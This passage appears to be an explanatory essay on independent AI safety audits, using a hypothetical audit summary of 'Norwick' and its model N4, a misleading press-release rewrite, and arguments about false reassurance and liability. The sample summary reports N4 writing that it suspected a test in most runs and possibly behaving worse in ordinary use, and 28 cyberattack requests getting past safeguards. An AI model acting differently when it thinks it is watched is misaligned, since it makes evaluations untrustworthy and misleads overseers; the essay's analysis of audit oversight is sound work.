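> This is the public summary of our audit of Norwick AI. From 11 January to 2 April, we examined whether Norwick followed its safety framework when it released its model N4 on 1 March 2027, and whether N4's safeguards blocked requests for help with cyberattacks. We did not examine biological risks, the security of model weights or any other model. Norwick gave us N4 with and without safeguards, its written reasoning, the release records and interviews with 12 staff. It refused to give us the logs of the N4 agents that its own engineers use, or to let us read them on its premises, so we reach no conclusion about N4's use inside the company. The audit is at level AAL-1. Our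 access to N4 and our time met the requirements for AAL-2, but we are not accredited and Norwick provides 40% of our income. We found that Norwick released N4 before finishing one of the four cyberattack tests that its framework requires, and found no other material departure from the framework. The safeguards blocked 372 of our 400 requests (93%, with a 95% confidence interval of 90% to 95%). N4 wrote that it suspected a test in 61% of these runs, so it may behave worse in ordinary use. We did not assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Norwick removed our description of the 28 requests that succeeded, but restoring it would not change our conclusions. This audit expires on 2 October 2027, or sooner if Norwick retrains N4, relaxes a filter or gives N4 new tools.

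Norwick's press office could turn this into:

> Independent auditors have confirmed that Norwick's AI is safe. After almost three months of deep access, they found that our safeguards block 93% of cyberattacks and that we followed our safety framework, apart from a minor timing issue.

Much of this has some basis in the summary, but the overall message is false. The auditors did not assess whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and they examined only one model. The 93% refers to requests that the auditors wrote, but real attackers will write their own and try again when one fails. The "minor timing issue" is that Norwick released the model before finishing a required safety test. The press release also leaves out the refused logs and the expiry date, so a customer might still be relying on it in 2029.

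Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company publishes its own summary of an audit, the auditor should attest that the summary is fair. The audit contract could extend this to press releases and let the auditor publish a correction without the company's permission. They also propose a public tracker that would list each company's auditor and the auditor's latest conclusions, so that customers could compare those conclusions with the company's claims.

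### The charge of false reassurance

Some critics think a weak audit is worse than no audit. People who know that nobody has checked a developer stay wary, and may demand inspections or stricter laws. A favourable report removes that wariness even if the auditor could not have detected a serious problem. The developer gives up very little in return, since it can choose a small team, limit what the team publishes and end the arrangement if it becomes uncomfortable.

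Suppose one developer in ten has a serious problem, and a weak audit clears 95% of the sound developers and 80% of those with a problem. A clean report lowers the chance that a developer has a serious problem only from 10% to 8.6%. If legislators then dropped a plan for compulsory inspections that would have caught half of the problems, the public would be less safe than without the audit.

Gyges's essay calls the suggestion that METR could be a meaningful check on Anthropic so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that METR has only six embedded staff. He says that, in his experience, two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed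 up as assurance".

The reply is that the absence of an audit does not leave the public wary, because developers already publish reassuring documents about their own models. A limited outside review is better evidence than those documents. Audits also find faults, which is valuable even if they reassure no one. OpenAI, for example, patched weaknesses in its monitoring that two outsiders had found by attacking it for three weeks. Krell himself would rather have METR inside Anthropic than not.

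This is a good argument for doing the work, but it does not show that developers should be rewarded for a favourable result. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. The more a clean report allows a company to do or avoid, the greater the danger. A clear summary can prevent most of the harm if the report only adds to what people know, but a shallow audit can leave people unprotected if its report replaces an inspection or defeats a lawsuit. The final version of California's SB 813 makes an audit relevant but not conclusive in court, which is safer in this respect than the legal shield that legislators removed.
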